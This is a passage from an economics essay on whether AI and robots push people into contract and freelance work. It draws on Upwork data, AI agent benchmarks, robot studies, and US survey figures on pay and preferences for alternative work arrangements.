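The 7.8 percent is weaker evidence than it seems. The four contributions add up to predicted demand, so their total has to fall when demand in a field falls. Profiles also show what work people do, so if clients hire fewer translators, the word "translator" in a profile will start to predict fewer contracts, even if clients care just as much about finding a good translator. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the fall in the total is mechanical, but argue that the rise in the importance of price is not.

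Their other comparisons are more direct. Freelancers with strong profiles had always won more work than those with weak ones. In the last four quarters, that lead shrank by an extra 10.3 percent in the most exposed field, and the lead of expensive freelancers over cheap ones shrank by an extra 7.9 percent. Over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, the price effect was only 3.2 percent, which could be due to chance. The recent shift toward cheaper freelancers is the best evidence for commoditisation, because clients who saw a high price as a sign of quality would have shifted toward more expensive ones.

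The study can't show what happened to people who joined Upwork after 2022 or closed their accounts before March 2026. Newcomers also seem to be struggling. Huxiu's article on several freelance platforms, *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), reports that entry-level projects fell from almost 15 percent of Upwork's postings in 2024 to under 9 percent in 2025. The number of entry-level projects fell 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026, while postings overall fell 19.1 percent. Clients wanted expert experience for nearly half of the AI-related projects in IT and networking.

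Experience adds less to freelancers' pay in fields that AI does well, but in growing fields such as machine learning, clients often won't hire without it. Research by Teutloff and colleagues, summarised in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, found that demand in these growing fields rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. Beginners, who could once build a reputation with $50 translations, now have fewer ways to start. *From Producing to Validating* adds that freelancers under pressure to earn may let AI do work they would have learned from, and fall further behind. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure how much skill they lose.

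Freelancers can use AI to work faster, but they may not benefit from the time they save. If a client knows that a ten-hour job now takes four hours, she may offer to pay for only four. In interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) found that most used generative AI. Most of those users expected it to shrink their market, but they usually thought it would replace other people rather than themselves.

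### What clients ask for now

In November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint study of how demand for freelance work has changed. It compares what people use ChatGPT for with the jobs clients post on Upwork. Three of the six researchers work for OpenAI and three for Upwork. Both companies gain if the public believes that AI changes freelance work without destroying it, because OpenAI sells software that might replace freelancers and Upwork earns money when clients hire them.

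People mostly use ChatGPT for different work from what clients buy on Upwork. Content writing made up 14.5 percent of sampled ChatGPT conversations and 1.3 percent of Upwork postings, while video and animation made up 1 percent of conversations and 10 percent of postings. For 63 kinds of work, Chin and colleagues measured ChatGPT use relative to each kind's share of Upwork postings in early 2023. In 43 of them, the pattern was consistent with ChatGPT simply replacing freelancers, because clients posted relatively less of the work that people often did with ChatGPT and relatively more of the work that people rarely did with it.

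The other 20 did not fit the pattern. Customer service slightly increased its share of postings in the year to mid-2026, even though it is common in ChatGPT conversations. Web development lost the most share despite being rare in them, possibly because people build websites with specialised AI coding tools, which a sample of ChatGPT conversations would largely miss.

In the headline summary of its *Work at the Frontier* announcement, OpenAI reported that AI-related projects have larger budgets. Chin and colleagues counted a posting as AI-related if it asked for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve AI output. Fixed-price budgets for such projects were 52 percent higher than for other projects in the same kind of work and the same month. Data from hourly contracts help explain the larger budgets. Clients offered only 1.5 percent more per hour for AI-related work, but freelancers worked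 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days.

Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* makes a much stronger claim, that freelancers who do AI-related work earn over 40 percent more per hour than others. But AI work includes a lot of software development, which pays well with or without AI. The 40 percent figure also measures what freelancers receive, while the 1.5 percent figure measures what clients offer. The 1.5 percent is more relevant to a designer deciding whether to start taking AI projects.

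The AI label also covers jobs as different as generating product pictures for $30 and spending two months connecting a chatbot to a hospital's booking system. Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90 percent in the year to early 2026, but the average contract paid 13 percent less, according to Huxiu.

Clients also combine tasks differently. Among AI-related postings with at least two tasks, 8.4 percent of task pairs were ones that clients had rarely requested before generative AI, compared with 2.4 percent in other postings. A client might now ask one person for AI-generated video, editing and motion graphics. Most of these pairs joined existing tasks, so they are new combinations of old work more than new occupations.

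These comparisons between postings don't show that adding AI to a project increases its budget. Shares of postings also don't show whether the total is growing. Video's share could rise while the number of video projects falls, if the number of other projects falls faster.

### Upwork's shrinking total

Upwork's financial reports show that clients spent slightly more in total in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Its chief executive, Hayden Brown, said the company was "now on the path to sustained, multi-year growth" (Upwork 2025). A year later, total spending was 10 percent lower.

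| Quarter | Client spending ($ million) | Active clients at the end |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 998 | 855,000 |
| April–June 2025 | 1,003 | 796,000 |
| July–September 2025 | 1,018 | 794,000 |
| April–June 2026 | 966 | 763,000 |
| July–September 2026 | 914 | about 717,000 |

*The last number of clients is an estimate from the company's figures for total spending and spending per client.*

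The remaining clients are buying more. Upwork (2026) told investors that spending per contract was 9 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If total spending fell by 10 percent over the same period, the number of contracts must have fallen by about 18 percent, close to the 19 percent drop in postings that Huxiu reports for the first half of the year.

Spending on freelancers with AI skills rose by 55 percent to $112 million, a gain of about $40 million. Spending on all other freelancers therefore fell from about $945 million to $802 million, or 15 percent, and the growth in AI work made up for a little over a quarter of that loss. Even these figures may overstate the gain from AI work, because a copywriter who adds "AI content editing" to her profile could move her income from one group to the other without changing what she does.

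Upwork has become more pessimistic about automation. In June 2025 its data showed AI replacing simple, repetitive work while creating demand elsewhere, according to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025). By August 2026 Brown was telling analysts that simple work was disappearing sooner than the company had expected. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that Upwork had previously identified about 10 percent of client spending as especially exposed to automation.

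That exposed tenth was worth about $100 million a quarter. Spending outside the AI group fell by $143 million, so losing all of that tenth would not explain the whole drop. Either AI is replacing more work than the company thought, or something else is reducing demand. Upwork blames changes to Google's search engine, which now sends it fewer new clients. It has cut its revenue forecast on the assumption that this will get worse, and the forecast also assumes no improvement in the labour market. The published figures do not separate these causes.

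### Whether AI can complete whole projects

Much of this decline happened before AI systems could do most freelance projects from start to finish. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) measured that ability on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including animations, architectural drawings and data analysis. The projects had a median completion time of about 11 hours and a median price of around $200. An AI agent, a system that can carry out many steps by itself, received the client's instructions and files and had to deliver a finished product. Human judges decided whether the product was at least as good as the freelancer's.

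In October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Some agents delivered damaged files or videos that were far too short. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent, while another of its models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21 percent.

AI agents can change what clients do even if their success rate is well below 100 percent. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, and a client can pay $10 to have an agent attempt it and spend half an hour of her time, worth $20, checking the result. If the agent fails, she hires the freelancer.

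- With a success rate of 2.5 percent, trying the agent first costs $225 on average, so she should go straight to the freelancer.
- With a success rate of 41.3 percent, it costs about $147, so she should try the agent first. Freelancers would then lose two in five of these projects.

The agent is worth trying once it succeeds 15 percent of the time, a rate the best systems passed at some point in the 13 months between the two results. The calculation assumes that the client can recognise bad work. A restaurant owner can see that a poster is ugly, but she may not notice an error in a structural drawing, and she would still want someone to be responsible for mistakes in it.

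The test also leaves out projects that depend on talking with the client or working in a team. A client who asks for a modern logo often doesn't know what she means by that until she has seen several versions. Freelancers who are good at that part of the job have more protection than you would expect from the 41.3 percent figure, though they may do fewer paid hours once an agent produces the drafts.

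We would expect AI to affect small projects first. According to Huxiu, Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was reducing clients' activity on contracts of $500 or less. That decline came before the November result. If clients start using the newest agents for the kinds of project in the index, Upwork's 2027 figures should show further losses in design and perhaps the first fall in video's share of postings, which was still growing in mid-2026.

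### Contract work that AI creates

AI also creates new work for freelancers. PYMNTS reports that clients increasingly hire people to finish or fix projects they started with AI, for example to turn AI-generated code into a working website or to improve a machine translation. A client who used to pay for a translation may now pay only for a few hours of correction, which counts as new AI-related work but earns the translator less.

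AI companies also use contractors to help build their models. These workers write example answers, label images and grade what a model produces. A lawyer might write a difficult question about a lease, list the points a good answer must contain, and score several attempts by the model. The company uses the scores to train the next version. Recruiting firms such as Mercor and Scale AI find these people and usually hire them as independent contractors, so the work counts as alternative work. Some of it is also done through Upwork, where Chin and colleagues treat AI support, training and labelling as one of eight types of AI work.

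Reliable figures are scarce because government surveys have no separate category for this work. In one of the larger disclosures, Mercor said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day, at an average of $85 an hour. At that rate, $1.5 million buys about 17,600 hours a day, which is 35 minutes per contractor, or the equivalent of roughly 3,100 full-time workers. If the true average rate was lower, contractors worked more hours, but most of the 30,000 clearly did not make a living from Mercor alone. As with Uber's drivers, counting everyone on the books greatly overstates the number of jobs.

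Mercor's payments were still large next to the freelance market. They came to nearly $140 million a quarter, about as much as spending on Upwork outside AI work fell over the following year. But the money goes to different people. A rate of $85 an hour attracts doctors, lawyers and scientists, and a copywriter who has lost her clients can't easily do the same work.

The work can also end suddenly. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI had dismissed about 500 people, mostly generalists, who labelled and prepared its training data, and planned to hire many more specialists. A project ends when the company has enough examples, or when the model does the task too well for non-specialists' corrections to help. Contractors therefore need more and more specialised knowledge to stay useful. No published data show how long a typical project lasts.

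Upwork says it has about 80,000 specialists who can design, build, deploy or train AI systems. The figure counts everyone who offers these skills, whether or not they have work.

### One marketplace and the whole economy

Upwork is shrinking and its mix of work is changing, but freelancing as a whole may not be shrinking. Upwork's own survey points to growth, though the survey's definition of freelancing is unclear. Freelancers may also be finding clients elsewhere, such as through old colleagues or rival sites.

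Some of the work may have moved onto payrolls. Upwork has expanded an "employer of record" service, in which a company legally employs someone on behalf of a client who directs the work. Upwork (2026) reported that client spending on the service rose by 29 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Like Britain's umbrella companies, the service can turn a contractor into an employee without changing the work.

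Upwork is also tiny compared with the labour market. Clients spent about $3.9 billion on it in the year to September 2026. Even if freelancers had received all of that money, it would have supported fewer than 100,000 people worldwide at $40,000 a year each. The United States alone had 11.9 million independent contractors in 2023, and about 160 million people at work. Even if all of Upwork's freelancers lived there, its closure would have hardly any effect on American employment statistics.

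Most online freelancers do the work only occasionally. In Siddiq and Zhang's data, freelancers won no contracts in 52 percent of the quarters. Many presumably have another job or other clients, so losing an Upwork project reduces their income without making them unemployed. Others live in countries such as Bangladesh, where a lost contract does not affect American job growth, even if the client is American.

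Even the best studies measure only differences between fields. If AI reduced demand for every kind of freelance work by 10 percent, a comparison between translators and photographers would show no effect. Freelancers who switch fields can also hide part of the effect. The displaced copyeditors in Hui's study may have started competing for data entry work, which would have hurt the comparison group and made the estimated effect of ChatGPT too small.

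These records also cannot show what clients do with the money they save. A furniture shop that no longer pays for product descriptions might hire a second delivery driver, and that job would appear in payroll statistics with no link to the freelancer who lost the work.

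## Whether automation pushes people into contract work

Online freelancers worked for themselves before generative AI arrived, so their losses show what happens to contract work when software can do it. Andrew Yang, by contrast, assumed that machines take away people's regular jobs and that those people become contractors. Economists have tested parts of this sequence, and the few who have linked machines to the kind of contract people get next found effects that were small or differed between industries.

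### Two ways technology could increase contract work

Suppose a car-parts factory installs welding robots and dismisses 20 welders. Nearby factories are doing the same, so hardly anyone is hiring welders. One of the 20 starts delivering food through an app, and another takes short assignments through a temp agency. If this happens often enough, automation raises the share of people in alternative work while the unemployment rate stays low.

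Any of these steps can fail. The factory could give the welders other tasks or wait for some of them to retire. Another employer could hire them into regular jobs. Some might claim disability benefits or stop looking for work instead of becoming contractors.

Technology could also increase contract work without displacing anyone. Suppose an insurer employs 50 clerks to check claims, and a manager has to sit among them to see who is careful. New software splits each claim into steps, times them and scores the result. The insurer can now buy the same work from an outside company, pay per claim and still check the quality, so it transfers the 50 clerks to a contractor. Katz and Krueger (2017) list technology that standardises work and makes supervision cheaper as one possible reason for the growth of alternative work. They also suggest a weak labour market, an ageing workforce and David Weil's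 explanation, that large companies want to avoid sharing profits with low-paid staff.

When an insurer outsources claims checking, its clerks go straight to a new employer and people still do the work. Welders replaced by machines are out of work for a while, and nobody does their old job. So if displacement is the main cause of contract work, people who enter it should often have lost a job shortly before, and there should be more of them where machines spread fastest. If cheaper outsourcing is the main cause, contract firms should grow even when few people are unemployed. The same job could be outsourced first and automated later, because work that an insurer has split into timed and scored steps is easier to automate.

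### What people do after losing a job

Katz and Krueger tested the last part of the welders' story by linking people's answers in two surveys taken at different times, to see whether those unemployed in the first were more likely to be in alternative work in the second. They did this for two groups of workers. One group came from the government's monthly survey and the 2005 supplement. The other came from the RAND panel behind the 94 percent figure, whose members had answered questions about the financial crisis two and a half years earlier.

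| | Government survey, 2004 to 2005 | RAND panel, 2013 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers followed | 13,387 | 1,054 |
| Unemployed at the start | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| In alternative work at the end | 9.9% | 12.3% |
| Extra chance of alternative work after unemployment | 7.5 points | 6.8 points |
| The same, adjusted for personal characteristics and earlier self-employment | 12.1 points | 17.3 points |
| Margin of error on the adjusted figure | about 5 points either way | about 14 points either way |

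*The margins of error are calculated from the published standard errors.*

In government data, most people who had been unemployed and were working again a year later had found regular jobs. About a sixth were in alternative work, compared with about a tenth of other workers. The RAND estimate is higher but is based on only about 50 unemployed people.

Unemployment may also not cause all the difference. Someone who goes from one agency assignment to the next is often unemployed in between and will probably be on another assignment a year later. The researchers adjusted for earlier self-employment, but not for earlier temporary or on-call work.

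In the government data, unemployment raised the chance of becoming an independent contractor, an on-call worker or an agency temp, but had no clear effect on the chance of working for a contract firm. That fits the clerks' case, since they would never have been unemployed, but the evidence is weak because the sample contained few contract-firm workers. The effect of unemployment was also no larger for people over 40, although alternative work grew fastest among older people in the RAND panel.

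None of this shows that automation was the cause, because the surveys recorded that people were unemployed but not why. The data don't distinguish between a cashier whose shop went bankrupt, a welder replaced by a robot, and an assembler whose factory lost its customers to Chinese imports.

Emilie Jackson, one of the economists behind the tax studies of gig work, used US tax records to follow people who had lost their jobs. She estimated how the availability of gig work affects unemployed people by using two differences. Platforms such as Uber and TaskRabbit reached different counties at different times, and some people were more likely than others to try gig work, judging by their circumstances before they lost their jobs.

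Where gig work was available, more people did it after losing a job, and their incomes fell less at first. But they tended to stay in it and were less likely to return to a wage job. Several years later, people aged 25 to 54 had significantly lower incomes than comparable people without access to gig work. Among those aged 55 and over, more gig work was associated with claiming Social Security retirement benefits later and receiving disability benefits less often.

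The lower incomes may come from missed promotions and experience, or from time spent driving instead of applying for jobs. Some people may have accepted less money for the freedom to choose their hours. Jackson's method identifies the effect of the platform apps that offered people an alternative, not the effect of whatever caused the layoffs.

Research on laid-off workers in places that Uber had entered supports the first half of Jackson's result. These workers were 3.8 percent less likely to receive unemployment benefits. They also relied less on household debt and missed fewer payments, according to the Kelley School of Business. The school reports that many people in this position see gig work as a short-term solution, but Jackson's findings suggest that it lasts longer than many of them expect.

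### Robots and local employment

Industrial robots are the easiest kind of automation to study, because the International Federation of Robotics has counted them by country and industry since 1993. Worldwide, 4.66 million were in use in 2024, 9 percent more than in 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

The best-known estimates of how robots affect American jobs come from *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), which compares commuting zones, the areas within which people live and travel to work, between 1990 and 2007. A zone with many car workers was more exposed to robots than one with many hospital and university workers, because car makers installed the most robots. A local boom could lead firms to both buy robots and hire people, so the researchers based their estimates on how fast European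 firms in the same industries adopted robots.

An early version of the study estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with a job by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points, and wages by 0.25 to 0.5 percent. In an area with 100,000 adults and 60,000 workers, 60 more robots would mean 180 to 340 fewer people with jobs.

This is good evidence that robots displaced people, but not that they pushed people into contract work. If all the displaced workers had moved into contract work, the share of people with a job would not have fallen. *Robots and Non-participation in the US* (Lerch, 2020) estimated that one additional robot drives two workers out of the labour force, and found no evidence that they moved away to look for work elsewhere. So robots may well have made the unemployment rate look better than the labour market was, because people left the workforce rather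 than going freelance.

Later research suggests that the job losses did not continue. Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, applied much the same method to 557 commuting zones from 2004 to 2016, almost exactly the period of the 94 percent claim. Over the whole period, robots did not lower the share of people with a job, and the estimates rule out a fall of more than about 0.02 points for each extra robot per thousand workers. Robots reduced employment early in the period, had almost no effect around 2010 and raised it afterwards. People aged 55 to 64 gained most and also filed fewer claims for disability benefits.

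The car industry took 81 percent of the robots that US firms installed in those years, so the results mostly describe areas that make cars. The study's employment figures also include contractors, so jobs in those areas could have shifted toward contract work without changing the results.

Robots reduced total employment in the United States but not in Germany or Japan, according to evidence collected in *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (2022). In Germany, each robot replaced about two factory jobs, but business services added enough jobs to offset the loss. Business services can include staffing agencies and cleaning contractors, so some of the new jobs may have been contract work.

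The number of robots added limits how much they could have contributed to the 94 percent. Altindag and colleagues calculate that the areas they studied added about 203,000 robots between 2004 and 2016. If each robot displaced two people and all of them became contractors, that would be about 400,000 people, or a little over 4 percent of the 9.1 million net growth in employment. At six people per robot, about the top of Acemoglu and Restrepo's early estimates, it would be 13 percent. This calculation leaves out software that automates office work, for which nobody has a similar count.

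### Robots and temporary contracts

The study closest to the welders' story is *Just reallocated?* (Cuccu and Royuela, 2023), which used Spanish social security records from 2001 to 2017 to follow dismissed workers who then found work elsewhere, about 1.39 million moves in all. It compared workers from sectors that were adding robots quickly with workers from other sectors. Like the American studies, it used the spread of robots abroad, here in Germany, Italy, France and Britain, to separate the effect of robots from that of local conditions.

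Middle- and low-skilled workers from sectors with more new robots were more likely to still be unemployed six months later. Those who did find work were more likely to take a job that required lower qualifications and to get it through a temporary agency. One more robot per thousand workers raised their chance of a lower-paying job by 1.9 percentage points. Harm was still detectable three years later, though high-skilled workers lost less.

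So the chain exists in Spain, but it seems to have affected few people. About 41 percent of middle- and low-skilled workers in the sample took a pay cut when they changed jobs, whatever sector they came from. On average, their old sector had added 0.08 robots per thousand workers the year before. At the estimated rate, that adds only about 0.15 percentage points to the 41 percent. Only 4.9 percent found their new job through an agency. Before they were dismissed, 83 percent had been on a temporary contract, so few were losing the kind of lasting job Yang had in mind.

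Cuccu and Royuela can identify robots as the cause if robot adoption abroad affected Spanish workers only through robots in Spain. But they measured robots by sector, so they can't tell whether a robot took a particular person's job. Some workers may have been at firms without robots that lost business to automated rivals. The sample also leaves out everyone who moved into self-employment, so the study doesn't cover freelancing.

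Spanish firms that buy robots also use temporary agencies more, but apparently for help with recruiting. *Robots and Firms' Labor Search* (Beneito, García-Vega and colleagues, 2024) followed firms from 1997 to 2016 and found that adopting robots raised the chance of using an agency by six to nearly nine percentage points. Yet the share of temporary workers in these firms did not rise. Fluctuating demand did not explain the result. The researchers think the firms wanted help finding people who could work with the new machines, since agencies test and screen candidates. Firms that combined robots with agencies had a further productivity gain of about 8 percent.

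This is evidence that automation can lead to agency hiring without anyone losing a job first. That conclusion holds only if firms with and without robots were otherwise on similar paths. A firm reorganising its whole workforce might have bought robots and hired agency workers as parts of the same plan.

Damiani, Pompei and Kleinknecht (2023), in *Robots, skills and temporary jobs*, studied who gets a temporary contract in industries that adopt robots. Their data cover more than 1.1 million employees in Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain in 2006, 2010 and 2014. They used robot adoption in Japan and South Korea to isolate the effect of robots. In the simplest comparison, ten more robots per thousand workers lowered the chance of having a temporary job by 3 percentage points, which is the opposite of what Yang's argument implies.

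The effect depended on the industry. A car maker needs engineers who know its products and work closely with the factory floor, so it has a reason to keep them. In industries like that, robots made temporary contracts less likely for high-skilled workers and made no significant difference for others. In the food industry, companies could train outside recruits in a week to monitor the new machines. In industries like this, ten more robots per thousand workers raised the chance of a temporary contract by 1 to 2 percentage points for medium- and high-skilled workers. But these industries added fewer than one robot per thousand workers over a typical decade, so the actual effect was perhaps a tenth of that.

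The researchers did not follow individuals, so they can't tell whether the people on temporary contracts had been displaced from other jobs. They also studied only employees, and many of those on temporary contracts may work directly for the factory, which would not count as alternative work.

According to research that Damiani and colleagues cite, Japanese firms that adopted robots cut back on part-time and temporary staff. This may be because those workers did the most routine tasks. If so, the robots reduced insecure work, much as driverless cars are starting to reduce work for Uber drivers.

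### The recession in the middle of the decade

The 94 percent figure compares one month in 2005 with a few weeks in 2015, with a deep recession in between. The share of the workforce unemployed at some point in the year rose from 9.5 percent in 2007 to 16.4 percent in 2009. Katz and Krueger multiplied this increase by 17 points, their highest estimate of how much unemployment raises a person's chance of being in alternative work, and got a rise of 1.2 points in alternative work. But the share unemployed at some point in the year averaged only 2.6 points higher over the decade than in the decade before, and the same calculation then gives a rise of 0.4 points.

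In 2017 Katz and Krueger concluded that the recession had played little part in the growth of alternative work, because they were comparing its effect with a rise of 5.1 percentage points. If alternative work rose by only 1 to 2 points, as they concluded in 2019, then the 0.4 of a point linked to unemployment is between a fifth and two-fifths of the rise. This assumes that unemployment caused the moves and that people stayed in contract work after the job market recovered, which Jackson's results make more plausible.

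Recessions also seem to have little effect on the total amount of alternative work. When unemployment rises, more people look for contract work, but firms also let agency workers go. Between 1990 and 2015, temporary agencies' share of employment fell by 0.12 percentage points for each one-point rise in the unemployment rate. Self-employment reported on tax returns rose slightly with unemployment, but tax credits may account for that. Together the two measures rose by 1.7 points between 2005 and 2014, and higher unemployment explained about 5 percent of that increase.

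The timing also counts against robots as the cause of the surge in contract work. Robots most clearly reduced American employment before 2007, and they seem to have stopped doing so by the second half of the 2005–2015 decade. If displaced factory workers had been moving into contract work, the surge should have come earlier and then faded. But the government's survey shows the share of workers in alternative work growing by less than a percentage point between 1995 and 2005.

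Firms tend to restructure during recessions, so some people who lost jobs in 2008 and 2009 may have lost them to machines their employers would have bought anyway. The unemployment figures don't show which workers these were.

Katz and Krueger concluded in 2017 that inequality, and technology that makes work easier to standardise and contract out, probably explained most of the rise. They reached this conclusion by elimination, after finding that unemployment and ageing explained little, and did not measure technology. It is a reasonable guess about the long-term growth of outsourcing, but it is weak evidence that software was spreading contract work quickly, because most of the rise they were explaining turned out to be an artefact of their survey panel.

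### Self-employment and AI

The available evidence suggests that automation does not push employees into self-employment. Between 2014 and 2019, across 30 European countries, employees whose work was exposed to labour-saving technology were less likely than others to become self-employed. Employees whose work was exposed to technology that makes people more productive moved more often from a job to solo self-employment, and also back again.

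*The automation of jobs* reports a similar pattern. People in occupations at high risk of automation were more likely to expect to lose their job, be demoted or have to start again in a new field. But people who switched to self-employment came more often from low-risk occupations, which suggests that they were taking an opportunity rather than being pushed out by automation. Both results are associations. People in low-risk occupations may have more savings or more useful contacts, either of which would make it easier to start a business.

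These findings predate generative AI, and there is still little direct evidence on whether people who lose office jobs to AI go on to freelance. The route may be harder for them than for the welders. A welder who starts delivering food enters a market that welding robots have not affected. A copywriter who loses her job to AI would naturally look for freelance copywriting, but clients there are cutting back for the same reason. She could still drive for a platform or take agency work, but she would have to leave her occupation.

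AI may also do most of its harm by slowing hiring. A study of people who lost their jobs would miss a graduate who starts freelancing after failing to find a first job.

Researchers could test this with existing surveys. The monthly household survey interviews many of the same people a year apart, which is how Katz and Krueger linked 2004 to 2005. Linking the 2025 or 2026 supplement to the previous year's survey in the same way would show whether people in occupations whose tasks AI does well were more likely than others to become contractors, and whether they had been unemployed in between. The sample would be small, since the 2005 link included only about 400 unemployed people across all occupations. Researchers could therefore detect only a large effect from a single round.

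## What the evidence means for full employment

Even if automation had pushed people into contract work, a low unemployment rate could still be good news if they liked the work and had enough of it. Yang's argument therefore holds only if alternative work is worse than a regular job, or unwanted, and the unemployment rate doesn't reflect this. The government's July 2023 survey shows that agency temps earn much less than regular employees and that many on-call workers would rather have a traditional job. But most independent contractors, who are nearly three-quarters of all alternative workers, prefer their arrangement to a traditional job. The unemployment rate did make the job market look better than it was in 2015, mainly because it didn't count people who had left the workforce or couldn't get enough hours as unemployed. There is much less sign of that in late 2026.

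### Pay, health insurance and preferences

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published these figures on people's main jobs in July 2023:

| Arrangement | Prefer it | Would prefer a traditional job | Median weekly pay, full-time workers | Health insurance through the job | Health insurance from any source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contractors | 80.3% | 8.3% | $949 | not published | 74.2% |
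| On-call workers | 40.6% | 41.6% | $1,125 | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Temporary help agency workers | 48.2% | 27.7% | $818 | 16.6% | 60.8% |
| Contract-firm workers | not given | not given | $1,014 | 40.2% | 79.4% |
| Traditional arrangements | – | – | $1,132 | 54.4% | 84.9% |

*The remaining workers in each row expressed no clear preference.*

Multiplying the share of each group that would rather have a traditional job by the group's size gives about 1 million contractors, 1.15 million on-call workers and 260,000 agency workers. Together they make up 1.5 percent of all workers. Even if every contract-firm worker also preferred a traditional job, the total would be only 2 percent.

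That total may be too low, because Abraham and colleagues found that surveys may miss about half of all contractors. The people missed are often young or work few hours, and they may be less content than the consultants and builders who readily call themselves contractors. If the survey missed another 11.9 million contractors, and they wanted traditional jobs as often as on-call workers do, the total would rise from 2.4 million to more than 7 million.

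The pay gaps partly reflect who does the work. Agency workers, for example, are concentrated in factory and transport jobs, which pay less under any work arrangement. Katz and Krueger found that contractors earned more per hour than similar employees in similar occupations. But contractors pay both halves of the Social Security and Medicare tax. If the medians in the table are before tax, a full-time contractor keeps about $815 a week after this tax and a full-time employee about $1,045, so the gap widens from 16 to 22 percent.

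Contingent workers, who don't expect their jobs to last, are also worse off than other workers. Those who worked full time earned $838 a week, 26 percent less than other full-time workers. Among all contingent workers, only a fifth had health insurance through their job, and 44.8 percent wanted a permanent job, while 40.8 percent preferred their current arrangement.

Unwanted agency work also seems to shrink when jobs are plentiful. In February 2005, when the unemployment rate was 5.4 percent, 56 percent of agency workers would have preferred a traditional job. By July 2023, when the rate was about 3.5 percent, that share had halved and the number of agency workers had fallen by more than a fifth. The most likely explanation is that many of the people who wanted to leave had found other work.

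### What people would give up for a different arrangement

The survey question doesn't specify what the traditional job would pay. Economists can learn more by having people choose between jobs with different wages. Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais did this in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (2017), while recruiting for an American call centre. They offered applicants a choice between a standard Monday-to-Friday, nine-to-five job and one other arrangement, and randomly varied the pay gap between the two.

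Most applicants would not give up pay to set their own hours, but a minority would give up a lot. On average, applicants would accept 8 percent less pay to work from home. They would accept 20 percent less to avoid a job in which the employer set their schedule at short notice, mostly because they disliked working evenings and weekends.

These results fit the survey. On-call workers, whose employers decide when they work, are the least content of the groups that answered the question. Contractors probably come disproportionately from the minority who value flexibility highly, as Uber drivers seem to. So their contentment is a poor guide to how a displaced welder, who had chosen a regular job, would feel about becoming a contractor.

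A deeper objection is that people learn to want what they can get. The social theorist Jon Elster discussed the problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Suppose a magazine cuts its staff writing jobs and its writers go freelance. After five years without seeing a staff job advertised, one of them may sincerely tell an interviewer that she prefers freelancing, but she might change her mind if the jobs came back.

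No single survey can rule out such adaptation, but it can't be very strong in general, because 42 percent of on-call workers still say they want a traditional job. Experiments don't entirely avoid the problem either. An applicant who can't afford childcare may accept lower pay to work from home, and an economist will record that as a preference for home working, though cheaper childcare might remove it.

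Alternative work is worse in some ways for most people who do it, particularly in health insurance, but a large majority of the contractors the survey found would still choose it. It is therefore a mistake to treat all 16 million alternative workers as lacking a proper job.

### One hour of work

Anyone who does at least one hour of paid work in the survey week counts as employed. Statisticians use this rule because it puts each person in one category and covers all the work that goes into national output.

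The rule affects few people directly, since only about 1 percent of Americans at work in a given week work fewer than five hours. A larger group works 20 hours a week and wants 40. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts them as working part time "for economic reasons", meaning they want full-time work but their employer cut their hours or they couldn't find a full-time job. The category can include freelancers who are short of clients, but not a contractor who works 50 hours a week for very little pay.

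A broader official rate adds these part-timers to the unemployed, along with people who want a job, are available and have looked in the past year but not in the past four weeks. Another useful measure is the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, since few people of that age are students or retired. Unlike the unemployment rate, this share doesn't improve when someone without a job gives up looking. The table compares these measures at three dates, beginning with the month the RAND survey ended.

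| Measure | November 2015 | November 2019 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | about 5% | about 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Part-timers who want full-time work | about 6.1 million | about 4.3 million | 4.5 million |
| Broader rate of underemployment | about 10% | about 7% | about 7.5% |
| Employment rate at ages 25 to 54 | about 77% | about 80% | 80.7% |

*The broader rate for 2026 is calculated from the figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics report for November.*

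In 2015, people had reason to distrust the unemployment rate. It was close to its level before the recession of 2007 to 2009, but the employment rate for people aged 25 to 54 was still about 3 percentage points below its pre-recession level, a gap of more than 3 million people. Contract work doesn't explain the gap, because contractors count as employed in both measures. Most of the gap had closed by late 2019, when Yang was campaigning.

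None of these measures shows how many more hours people want in total. The economists David Bell and David Blanchflower built an index that does, using European surveys of how many hours workers want. It adds up the extra hours that some people want and subtracts the hours that others would like to give up. Suppose two people each want ten more hours a week and three each want five fewer. The official approach might count two underemployed people, while the index would show a net shortage of five hours a week. In Britain, the index showed a shortage of hours for years after unemployment had recovered from the recession. The monthly American survey has no question about how many hours people want, so there is no official figure for late 2026.

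Other researchers set a much higher bar for a proper job. The Intellectualist (2026), in *Nearly One in Four in U.S. Labor Force Is Functionally Unemployed*, reports that the Ludwig Institute for Shared Economic Prosperity counted 23.5 percent of the labour force as functionally unemployed in October. That includes people who have too few hours or earn too little, as well as people without a job. A full-time cleaner on a very low wage can therefore count as functionally unemployed, even if her employer would give her overtime. This is a reasonable way to count people whose work doesn't support them, but faster job creation wouldn't necessarily help the cleaner.

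### Whether the labour force is shrinking

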